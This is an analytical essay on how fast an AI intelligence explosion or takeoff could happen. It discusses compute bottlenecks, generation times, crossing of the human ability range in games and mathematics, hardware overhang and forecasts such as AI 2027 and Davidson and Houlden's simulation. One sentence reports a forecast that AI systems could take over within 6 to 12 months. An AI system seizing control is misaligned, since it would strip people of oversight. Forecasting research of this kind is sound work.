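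Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, for frontier AI research. Their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so AI could plausibly accelerate its own progress without more chips. In the alternative, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is about 0, meaning that extra labour can barely substitute for computing.

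One of the two models counts a company's total research computing, and the other counts how many experiments close to the size of the largest training runs that computing can support. Suppose a company's research computing grows tenfold and its staff doubles. Each researcher now has five times as much computing, and if chips also got cheaper relative to salaries, the company appears to have replaced labour with computing. But suppose the largest training runs also grew tenfold and an experiment is only informative at close to that size. The company can then run no more useful experiments than before, and each researcher has half as many. By this second measure, cheaper chips didn't let the company replace any labour.

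Whether labour can replace computing therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, than better designs did. The study used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 worth of computing, which is cheap by the standards of a frontier company. But it examined improvements that other people had already found, and a method that works in a small system may fail in a large one.

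AI might ease the compute bottleneck by choosing experiments much better than people do. If one experiment in ten now teaches researchers something useful, perfect choices would make the same chips ten times as productive, but a company could make that gain only once. Better software also reduces the compute needed to train a system of any given ability, so an experiment on a past frontier system takes less compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest possible training run would stop growing too, so frontier-scale experiments would not need more compute, but the number a company could run would not increase either.

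Eth and Davidson allowed for this limit when they halved their estimate of r. They should have cut r much further if σ is close to 0, and may have cut it too far if σ is well above 1. Whitfill and Wu can't rule out either possibility with their data. They had trouble measuring both wages and research computing. AI companies also bought more chips and hired more researchers in the same years, so the effects are hard to separate in historical data.

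Ho and Whitfill argued for experiments instead in a 2025 Epoch AI article, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ. A company could, for example, give randomly chosen teams a tenth of their usual computing for several months and compare their results with those of the other teams. If the restricted teams did nearly as well, this would be good evidence that researchers can work around a shortage of computing. It would be weaker evidence about a takeoff, in which research labour might grow a thousandfold relative to computing rather than tenfold.

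### The time each round takes

A company has to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the time taken by one round of this loop the generation time. Jones's equation leaves out this delay by treating improvement as continuous, as if every advance in AI software immediately made all research a little faster.

Suppose a new system takes nine months of research and three months of training. AI researchers who work ten times as fast as people would finish the research in about four weeks, cutting the total time from twelve months to just under four. Even if they worked infinitely fast, the training would still take three months.

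If each round of AI improvement takes three months, only four rounds fit into a year. If each round doubles AI's ability, ability rises 16-fold over the year. If the rounds multiply it by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it rises 1,024-fold, and if the multipliers keep doubling, it rises another 67-million-fold in the second year. Ability is still finite at every date, whereas the growth equation can reach infinity in a finite time because it allows infinitely many tiny improvements before that point.

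Ord proves that growth can become unbounded by a finite date only if the durations of successive rounds of improvement add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into six months, and even a small fixed gain per round would be enough. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no limit. About 30 rounds would fit into the first year and more than 1,600 into the second, but the number in any year would be finite, so growth would remain bounded at every date even if the gains per round were larger.

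A rising growth rate doesn't show that ability will become infinite. Ord shows that if ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but ability would never become infinite. An observer might still expect infinite ability by some date, because in the growth equation a rising growth rate always leads to it.

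Generation time slows finite gains, which matter more in practice because nobody expects infinite ability. In the earlier example with r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the continuous equation gave a thousandfold gain in efficiency after 20 months. Suppose instead that research starts at the same rate, but each improved system arrives only at the end of a three-month round and works at a constant pace until its successor replaces it. The thousandfold gain then takes 33 months, about a year longer. Efficiency still reaches 37 times its starting level after two years and almost 48,000 times after three, so the wait for new systems delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

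Different parts of the loop take very different amounts of time. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, developing a better way to train a model takes months, and redesigning the scaffold, the software that organises a model's work, takes seconds. The short loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. A model that repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself also improved, so Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

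If generation time has a floor and each round raises ability by a constant proportion, growth accelerates only until generation time reaches the floor, then becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. With a 50% gain per round, a twelve-month generation raises ability 1.5-fold a year, a three-month generation about fivefold and a two-week generation almost 38,000-fold. The level of the floor therefore matters far more than whether one exists. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times, which would show how far those times had already fallen.

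Ability would eventually level off too. Ord points out that this could happen well below the limits of intelligence, for instance because the available training data lack information about some skills, or because neural networks are not the best design. An intelligence explosion might therefore end with systems that are far better than today's at some work but still mediocre at other work.

### Naam's case and the replies

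In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop is too weak to produce a fast takeoff soon. He estimates from current data that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He acknowledges that he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he asks for better data.

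*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) sums up Naam's reasons. AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each improvement in AI speeds up research by a smaller amount, and faster progress takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also sees no sign that progress is accelerating. That last point is now in dispute, because METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had accelerated and guessed that AI had caused most of the change.

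The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas share Naam's concern about costs. According to Smith, they find that AI progress has sped up but each unit has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But rising costs don't settle whether r is above 1, because progress in semiconductors also took more and more research for decades while r stayed far above 1.

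Naam's estimate of a weak loop could also be accurate now but too low later. In Tadepalli's model, when AI can do half of all research tasks and already supplies a thousand times as much labour as people do, doubling the AI workforce raises output by less than 1%. Once AI can do 99% of the tasks, the same doubling raises output by more than 90%. A weak loop could therefore become strong within a few years if capability kept improving. But a weak loop today is equally compatible with AI that stalls at 80% of the tasks.

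Much therefore depends on how fast AI is taking over the remaining work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers newer evidence, comparing the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies with extrapolations from METR's benchmark. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of a fast takeoff, overestimated task length by a factor of more than 100 in both cases.

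A gap of that kind may not matter much for whether progress accelerates. Tadepalli's capability returns depend on how fast the time horizon grows, so if the horizon on real tasks were always 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, the returns would be the same and the takeoff would come later. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, and slower growth would lower capability returns. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 3.45, they would fall below 1 if the horizon on real research grew at less than about 29% of the rate on METR's tasks. Starting from the median simulation, growth at half the rate would be enough. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish such a low rate, but similar figures over another year or two would be strong evidence against an explosion.

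Patel gives a reason to expect AI to catch up on the remaining research tasks. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks that AI improved so fast because it could practise on thousands of problems with checkable answers, and that AI research has checkable answers too. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

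A critic, Cindy Wu, replies that most of the work of building general AI is defining measures that a system can't score well on by cheating. Patel answers that good learning methods tend to work far beyond the measures their inventors used. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation and turned out to be good at generating text and images. He adds that the main improvements in pre-training data have come from better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

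This is a good answer to the worry that AI research is too vague for AI to learn. It is less convincing about speed. Checking a formal mathematical proof takes little computing power, but researchers may have to train one of the largest systems to find out whether a new training method works at that scale. AI could therefore become as good at designing training methods as it is at mathematics and still spend most of its time waiting for chips to test them on.

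Adding more AI researchers may also become less useful as their number grows. The essay *Lossy self-improvement*, on the blog Interconnects, predicts that as a company applies more agents and computing to a problem, repetition and friction will increase, and progress will look more linear than exponential. Jones's equation already has a term for duplicated effort, λ, but the loss from duplication follows the same rule at every scale. Estimates of r come from fields with human workforces, so they may be too high for millions of AI agents with similar training and ideas. AI agents can share their work easily, which might offset this, but nobody has yet run research on that scale to see which effect is larger.

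Even if Naam is right that the loop can't sustain itself, AI progress could still be very fast, and Naam himself expects it to be incredibly rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then never speeds it up further. Each year would then bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade, though this would not be an explosion in any mathematical sense.

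## Reasons human level might be passed quickly even without self-improvement

A fast takeoff doesn't require AI to greatly speed up AI research. AI might move quickly from ordinary to exceptional ability because the two are close together, or because a company can run a million copies of its first human-level system. A better learning method could also cause rapid progress, especially if it could run on chips that companies had already built.

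### The narrow-range argument

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a scale of intelligence should start with a mouse and a chimpanzee and continue far past Einstein, instead of running from the village idiot to Einstein as people tend to picture it. On the longer scale, the idiot and Einstein are very close together, because their brains have the same parts and differ by perhaps a few minor genes. AI that improved at a steady pace would therefore spend a long time below human level and then pass nearly everyone at once.

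Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) shows that the time AI takes to cross the human range depends on how wide that range is. Suppose AI gains two points a year. If the village idiot scores 60 and Einstein 200, AI takes 70 years to get from one to the other. If they score 90 and 100, it takes five. Alexander prefers the second scale because evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, only about five million to get from chimpanzees to people, and no extra time to produce Einstein. But evolution was mostly changing other traits during those fifty million years, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) points out, so the time it took is a poor measure of how hard intelligence is to design.

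Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the similarity of human brains does not show that AI could progress easily from low to high human intelligence. The paper compares people to rocket cars of the same design, some of which barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic can make a broken car fast in an afternoon, but an inventor whose first car has just managed to crawl may be two centuries away from building a rocket car. Similarly, people of low ability may have the same excellent brain design as everyone else, but more harmful mutations. Because new mutations keep appearing, people would vary in intelligence however hard the design was to improve.

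The range may also be wider than Yudkowsky thinks. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that in many mental tasks the typical practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. If Grace is right, though, we can learn little about AI from human variation, whether it is wide or narrow. A better test is how long AI has taken to cross the human range.

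### Records from games and image recognition

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has compiled such times for several tasks.

| Task | From first attempt to the bottom of the human range | Across the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | less than 19 years | more than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years (around 1956 to 1994) |
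| StarCraft | no figure | about 20 years, to high professional level |
| Image classification | more than 14 years | 3 years, from untrained to trained person |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures from 1957, when a program had a beginner's rating of about 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person's rating through 2020. The early ratings come from a chart whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing took at most 49 years.

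If the human range were narrow, AI should have taken much less time to cross it than to reach it. The opposite happened in all three board games, including draughts (dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). A summary by AI Impacts (2020) also reports a long crossing for the video game StarCraft. Only the image results, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), fit the prediction, and the range they use tops out at a trained person rather than a world champion.

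Games may be a poor test of Yudkowsky's claim, however, because it is about general intelligence. A chess program plays like a beginner almost from the start because programmers give it the rules, whereas a general system has to acquire language and common sense before it can match anyone.

How long AI takes to cross the human range in a game depends on the skill level at which measurement starts. For takeoff, the top of the range matters more than the whole range, since the transition starts from skilled people. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on average between 1957 and 2006. At that pace, going from professional level, around 2200, to Rybka's rating would have taken about 16 years. Progress in Go was much faster. As Alexander notes, no program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, and in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games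 to one. By October 2017, a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. In about two years, computers had gone from below professional level to far above the best player.

### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics is the fullest recent case, and the top of the range went by quickly there too.

| Date | Result | Months since July 2024 |
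|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems score 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold | 0 |
| July 2025 | Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each score 35 points, enough for gold | 12 |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's model resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture | 22 |
| July 2026 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieve perfect Olympiad scores, AFP reports | 24 |
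| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | 26 |
| November 2026 | A mathematician at Anthropic and the AI model Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | 28 |

AI thus went from performing just below the best school students to solving the most famous open problem in mathematics in 28 months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the last six months of that period, when OpenAI also released 706 significant results at once in October. If we count from 1956, when the Logic Theorist program proved theorems from a logic textbook, it took 70 years.

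Few people expected the last stage to be so short. On 3 September, Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem was still open, though he thought a mainly AI-generated solution was increasingly realistic. OpenAI announced its solution five days later. According to Williams, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and expert forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

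*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on a rival proof, called the Navier–Stokes solution a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In chess, a program's rating passed every human's nine years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, whereas the Riemann proof came ten weeks after the Navier–Stokes solution.

These results don't establish how far AI now exceeds human ability. The Riemann proof was a joint effort in which the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person could prove the hypothesis unaided in the same year.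 The 706 results in one release are better evidence of superhuman output, since no mathematician works at that rate.

In mathematics, AI went from strong student to the research frontier in about two years. This isn't a clean example of progress without self-improvement, because by 2026 AI was already helping its developers with their research. The developers were also using far more computing than in 2024.

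### Fields with checkable answers

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof ran to 17 million lines, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, without anyone having to understand it first. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

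Patel argues that AI can practise during training on problems whose answers can be checked. Checking also helps after training. If a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a thousand, 3,000 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a reliable checker can identify it. A system that gave the right business advice equally rarely would be useless, because nobody could pick out the good answer.

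Most work is harder to score than games or mathematics, which have exact rules. A manager or a nurse has to act on incomplete information and may not learn for months whether a decision was right. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research falls in between, since only some of its results are easy to score.

Comparing speeds across fields is difficult. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) attempts it, but for some benchmarks it has only estimates of how long the tasks take people, and it had to use an entirely different method for Tesla's self-driving software. Checkable answers don't guarantee fast progress, since chess always had them and computers still took half a century to cross the range of human ability.

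### Copying and speed

Once a company has trained a human-level system, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, expected a leading AI company to go from a few hundred human researchers to tens of millions of AI copies, more than 100,000 times as many, working at ten or more times human speed. The copies could design drugs or weapons instead of better AI, so the argument still applies if using AI to improve AI yields little.

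Faster computers might add to the effect. Alexander imagined moving an AI from hardware like that of AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, to a supercomputer 200 times as powerful. If the AI had been making one major discovery every five years, it would now make one about every nine days. This assumes that it can think 200 times faster, but extra processors often don't help that much because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, as they do in large workforces.

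The economist Robin Hanson, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk cites, argues that faster minds would raise economic output once but not its growth rate. One large jump might be enough for a fast takeoff. But the jump may be less sudden than the argument for fast takeoff implies, because companies can also run millions of copies of systems slightly below human level. A large AI workforce would appear all at once only if those weaker systems were of little use.

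Whether a large workforce of AI copies counts as superhuman depends on the definition. Bostrom's takeoff ends only when a system far exceeds the combined abilities of all humanity, and a company could get some of the way there just by running more copies. If the definition requires abilities well above any person's, a million copies of a competent engineer might not qualify.

### Chips already built

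New AI methods have usually needed years of scaling up before they had much effect. The transformer dates from 2017, and ChatGPT came out five years later. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander's 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of that delay to scaling up. A method invented in 2030 could skip that stage, because AI companies would already have enough chips to train systems the size of a human brain. This unused potential is usually called a hardware overhang.

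The overhang could be large. If a new method learned as efficiently as Eth and Davidson estimate the brain does, the computing power used for one of the largest training runs of early 2025 could train nearly a hundred human-level systems.

Alexander himself doubts that a new method would cause a jump. He expects companies to keep enlarging language models as long as that works, and to look seriously at alternatives only when that stops working. The new method would then start roughly where the old one left off and continue at the same pace. This is plausible if companies adopt the method because they need it, but less plausible if the method is far more efficient from the beginning.

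An older version of the argument is much less convincing now. Bostrom suggested that investment in hardware might rise sharply once a system had reached human level. The Center on Long-Term Risk replied that investors would not wait that long, and they haven't. It also doubted that even fifty times as much hardware would make a great difference, since it would provide fifty human-level AIs instead of one. Alexander's supercomputer example has a similar weakness today, because leading AI companies already train their systems on some of the most powerful computers in the world.

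### A new learning algorithm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects that language models will never become superintelligent and that a different kind of learning algorithm will. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, which he sees as a single, fairly uniform learning system that starts out almost blank and has a design simple enough to fit in the genome. People learned both to farm and to build rockets with this same design. Byrnes guesses that an artificial version could run on about one gaming graphics card and train to adult human level in a couple of weeks.

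He also thinks that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, which a team of fifteen could finish in two years. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. His reason is that language models get much of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them nothing to imitate beyond human knowledge. An algorithm that worked things out for itself would have no such shortcut, so anything that could stop it from becoming superhuman would probably have stopped it from reaching human level. Most of the difficult work would therefore be over by the time people first noticed it, and its developers could then make it larger and faster.

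The last two years of the Go record fit this pattern, since a new method replaced programs that had improved slowly for decades. But AI has few precedents as large as Byrnes's argument requires. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw the choice of one reasonable design over another make a huge difference, and he found that getting many details right mattered more. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake.

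Another reply, in the style of Christiano, is that developers could use size and speed to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses before it reached human level, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck took a long time to remove, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. His not seeing one is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody has built the algorithm and its bottlenecks may not be visible yet. The cortex is evidence that a powerful learning algorithm is possible, but we can't infer from it how many person-years of work separate a mediocre version from a brilliant one.

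Byrnes's low opinion of language models also looks less justified than it did in 2025. He expected them to remain research tools, like search engines, and such a tool does not supply the crucial step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematics suits language models unusually well, and his standard is much broader, requiring an AI that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

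If Byrnes is right, the new kind of AI would probably have no public use before it became superintelligent. Society would then have no smaller harms from it to trace, however good its methods were.

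## How long the transition is expected to take

Published estimates of the length of takeoff range from seconds to decades. Some of that variation comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from people defining the start and end of takeoff differently.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Yudkowsky's estimate is the shortest and one of the vaguest. In 2013, using evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, he argued for an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, quotes the phrase but gives a more cautious forecast.

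Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected progress to come from many small improvements that companies copy or buy from one another, so that no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. He still thought that machines able to replace workers could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one system could improve alone. This affects how short a takeoff could be, because a system that has to wait for suppliers, customers and rivals can't go from human level to far beyond it in days.

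The "slow takeoff" that Christiano expects would still take only a few years, though the name makes it sound like the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Christiano expects this because weaker AI systems would be useful enough to transform the economy before stronger ones arrived. Suppose world output grows by 5% one year, and the growth rate then doubles every year, to 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% and 160%. This counts as a slow takeoff because output completes a four-year doubling just before the first one-year doubling begins, yet annual growth rises from 5% to 160% in five years.

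*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is compatible with his belief that progress is smooth, but it fits poorly with a four-year doubling of world output, because AI has not yet had a large effect on output. If AI went far beyond human level in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

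### Forecasts of about a year

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected that it would take perhaps less than a year to go from AI that can do all the work of AI researchers to vastly superhuman AI. He assumed that a company could run the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, and that they would speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. He did not assume a larger speed-up from roughly a million times as much labour because he thought computing power for experiments would be the most important bottleneck. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

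Aschenbrenner also reports what he considers the best counterargument, from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already research machine learning, so if extra research labour speeds up progress so much, they should be contributing more to the leading companies' systems than they do. The comparison is imperfect because academics usually can't see the companies' methods, but it is one of the few real examples of many researchers working with little computing power.

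The best-known forecast of a short takeoff is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), written as a story about the next few years. The forecasters set the crucial events in the year they thought most likely, although their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the story's takeoff as running from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The forecasters arrived at this duration by estimating how long human researchers would need for the same steps without AI, then adjusting for how much AI would speed up the work.

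By February 2026, measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if this continued, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, lasting about a year and a half instead of a year. Without counting any help from AI, they expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further.

The group then moved its dates forward three times in 2026:

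- **April:** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **August:** The dates in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were only slightly earlier, but came from better methods.
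- **November:** All the forecasters in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

These revisions mostly concern when takeoff starts, but the November forecast also has implications for how long it lasts. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If the superhuman researcher arrives during 2027, AI can reach that level before 2028 only if the step between the two takes months.

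The group made the November change mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The group looked for the error in its model but reached no firm conclusion. The new forecast therefore relies on a model that has just failed an important test by underestimating the speed-up.

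In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) also revises his forecast. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks these systems would make so much progress in one year that AI would match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

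Patel's forecast depends on AI research being like the parts of mathematics in which AI already excels. AI still shows little sign of founding new fields of mathematics, but AI companies need recipes that make training cheaper or models better, rather than new theory, and persistent searching can find such recipes. His example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen the value of its central idea, attention, before 2017. This is a reason to expect automated AI research soon. It is weaker evidence of how much progress would happen in the following year, which depends on computing power and on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

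### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden tried to calculate that amount. Their scenario starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Its stock of chips stays fixed after that, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. Three quantities largely determine the outcome.

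| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

**Initial speed-up.** Five AI researchers estimated that this workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, a mean of 5 implies that software progress would be ten times as fast. Estimating each source of speed-up separately gave 28 times. Davidson and Houlden also calculated a figure from a growth equation in which labour and computing matter equally. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it only by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work.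 Multiplying the two gives about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

That equation sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing at 1. Whitfill and Wu's data are also compatible with an elasticity close to 0. If labour and computing start out equally important and the elasticity is below 0.75, even unlimited labour can't speed up research eightfold.

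The estimate of r, the returns to software research, starts from Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition. Adjustments like those that Eth and Davidson made, for new abilities, improvements after the main training and a fixed stock of chips, raise it to about 3. It is then cut to 1.7 because past researchers kept getting bigger computers, which made new kinds of improvement possible. Returns are expected to worsen by 2030, which lowers the estimate to 1.2. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between the median of 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so the median is weak evidence that progress would accelerate.

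Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient AI training could become before it reaches its limits. They suppose that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would therefore be a gain of about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with a range from two to six. They add another four to ten for improvements beyond the brain, such as more data, better teaching material and learning rules that biology can't use. Effective compute, which combines chips with better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as one year of progress.

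The simulation then works through one doubling of software at a time. Software was doubling about every three months before full automation, by their estimate, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 11 days. Each later doubling takes:

time for the previous doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p, which has a median of 0.3, measures how much the pace rises when the number of researchers doubles, after allowing for duplicated work and a fixed supply of computing power. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last. But r falls steadily as software improves, and reaches zero when software hits its limit. In the median case, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, or after slightly less than two years' worth of progress, after which progress slows.

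Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and that it was unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten years of progress into that time. The table compares their unrounded results with what the same ranges imply if the initial speed-up stayed constant.

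| Progress at recent rates | Time taken | Simulation | Constant speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The feedback loop hardly changes the odds over a full year, because the runs that accelerate roughly balance the runs that slow down. The headline figures therefore depend mostly on the initial speed-up, which is based on a handful of interviews and an assumed elasticity. The loop has a much larger effect on short bursts, doubling the chance that three years of progress happen in four months.

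Three years of AI progress is a large step. It took about three years to go from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, to ChatGPT, and about three more to reach o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of early 2025. In the scenario, a step of that size would start from systems that already match top experts in AI research. Six years of progress might take a company from 30,000 expert-level AI systems thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed, according to a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Davidson and Houlden use.

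Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. It leaves out new chips, which would make progress faster. It also assumes that progress follows smooth trends, so it can't represent a sudden stall or a radically new kind of AI. Two variants gave similar results for three years of progress. One allows for the time it takes to train each new system, and gives a 57% chance of three years of progress and a 19% chance of ten. Developers can avoid much of that delay by giving up part of their gains. In a 2023 talk, Davidson gave the example of a company whose algorithms have become 10,000 times as efficient. It could train its next system for three months and get the full gain, or train for one month and still get a gain of more than 3,000 times. The other variant, in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation,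 raises the chance of ten years to 32%, probably because it also uses more generous values for r and the limits.

Critics have objected that the model's range for the upper limit on software gains is much too narrow. For example, Davidson and Houlden allow a factor of 3 to 30 for "fundamental improvements" on the brain's learning algorithm, but their sources don't rule out 300 or three million. The high guesses on their list multiply to 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, which they reduced to ten because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty is far wider than the model's range. When he raised the upper end from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, so the narrow range mostly understates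 the chance of the most extreme outcomes. He also conceded that the model treats data too simply, since much past progress came from using up the text on the internet, which AI researchers can't discover again.

### Why opposed estimates can agree

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | AI can improve itself | Superintelligence | Seconds to years | Self-improvement keeps paying off |
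| Christiano's slow takeoff, 2018 | World output begins a four-year doubling | Output doubles within a year | A few years | Weaker AI transforms the economy first |
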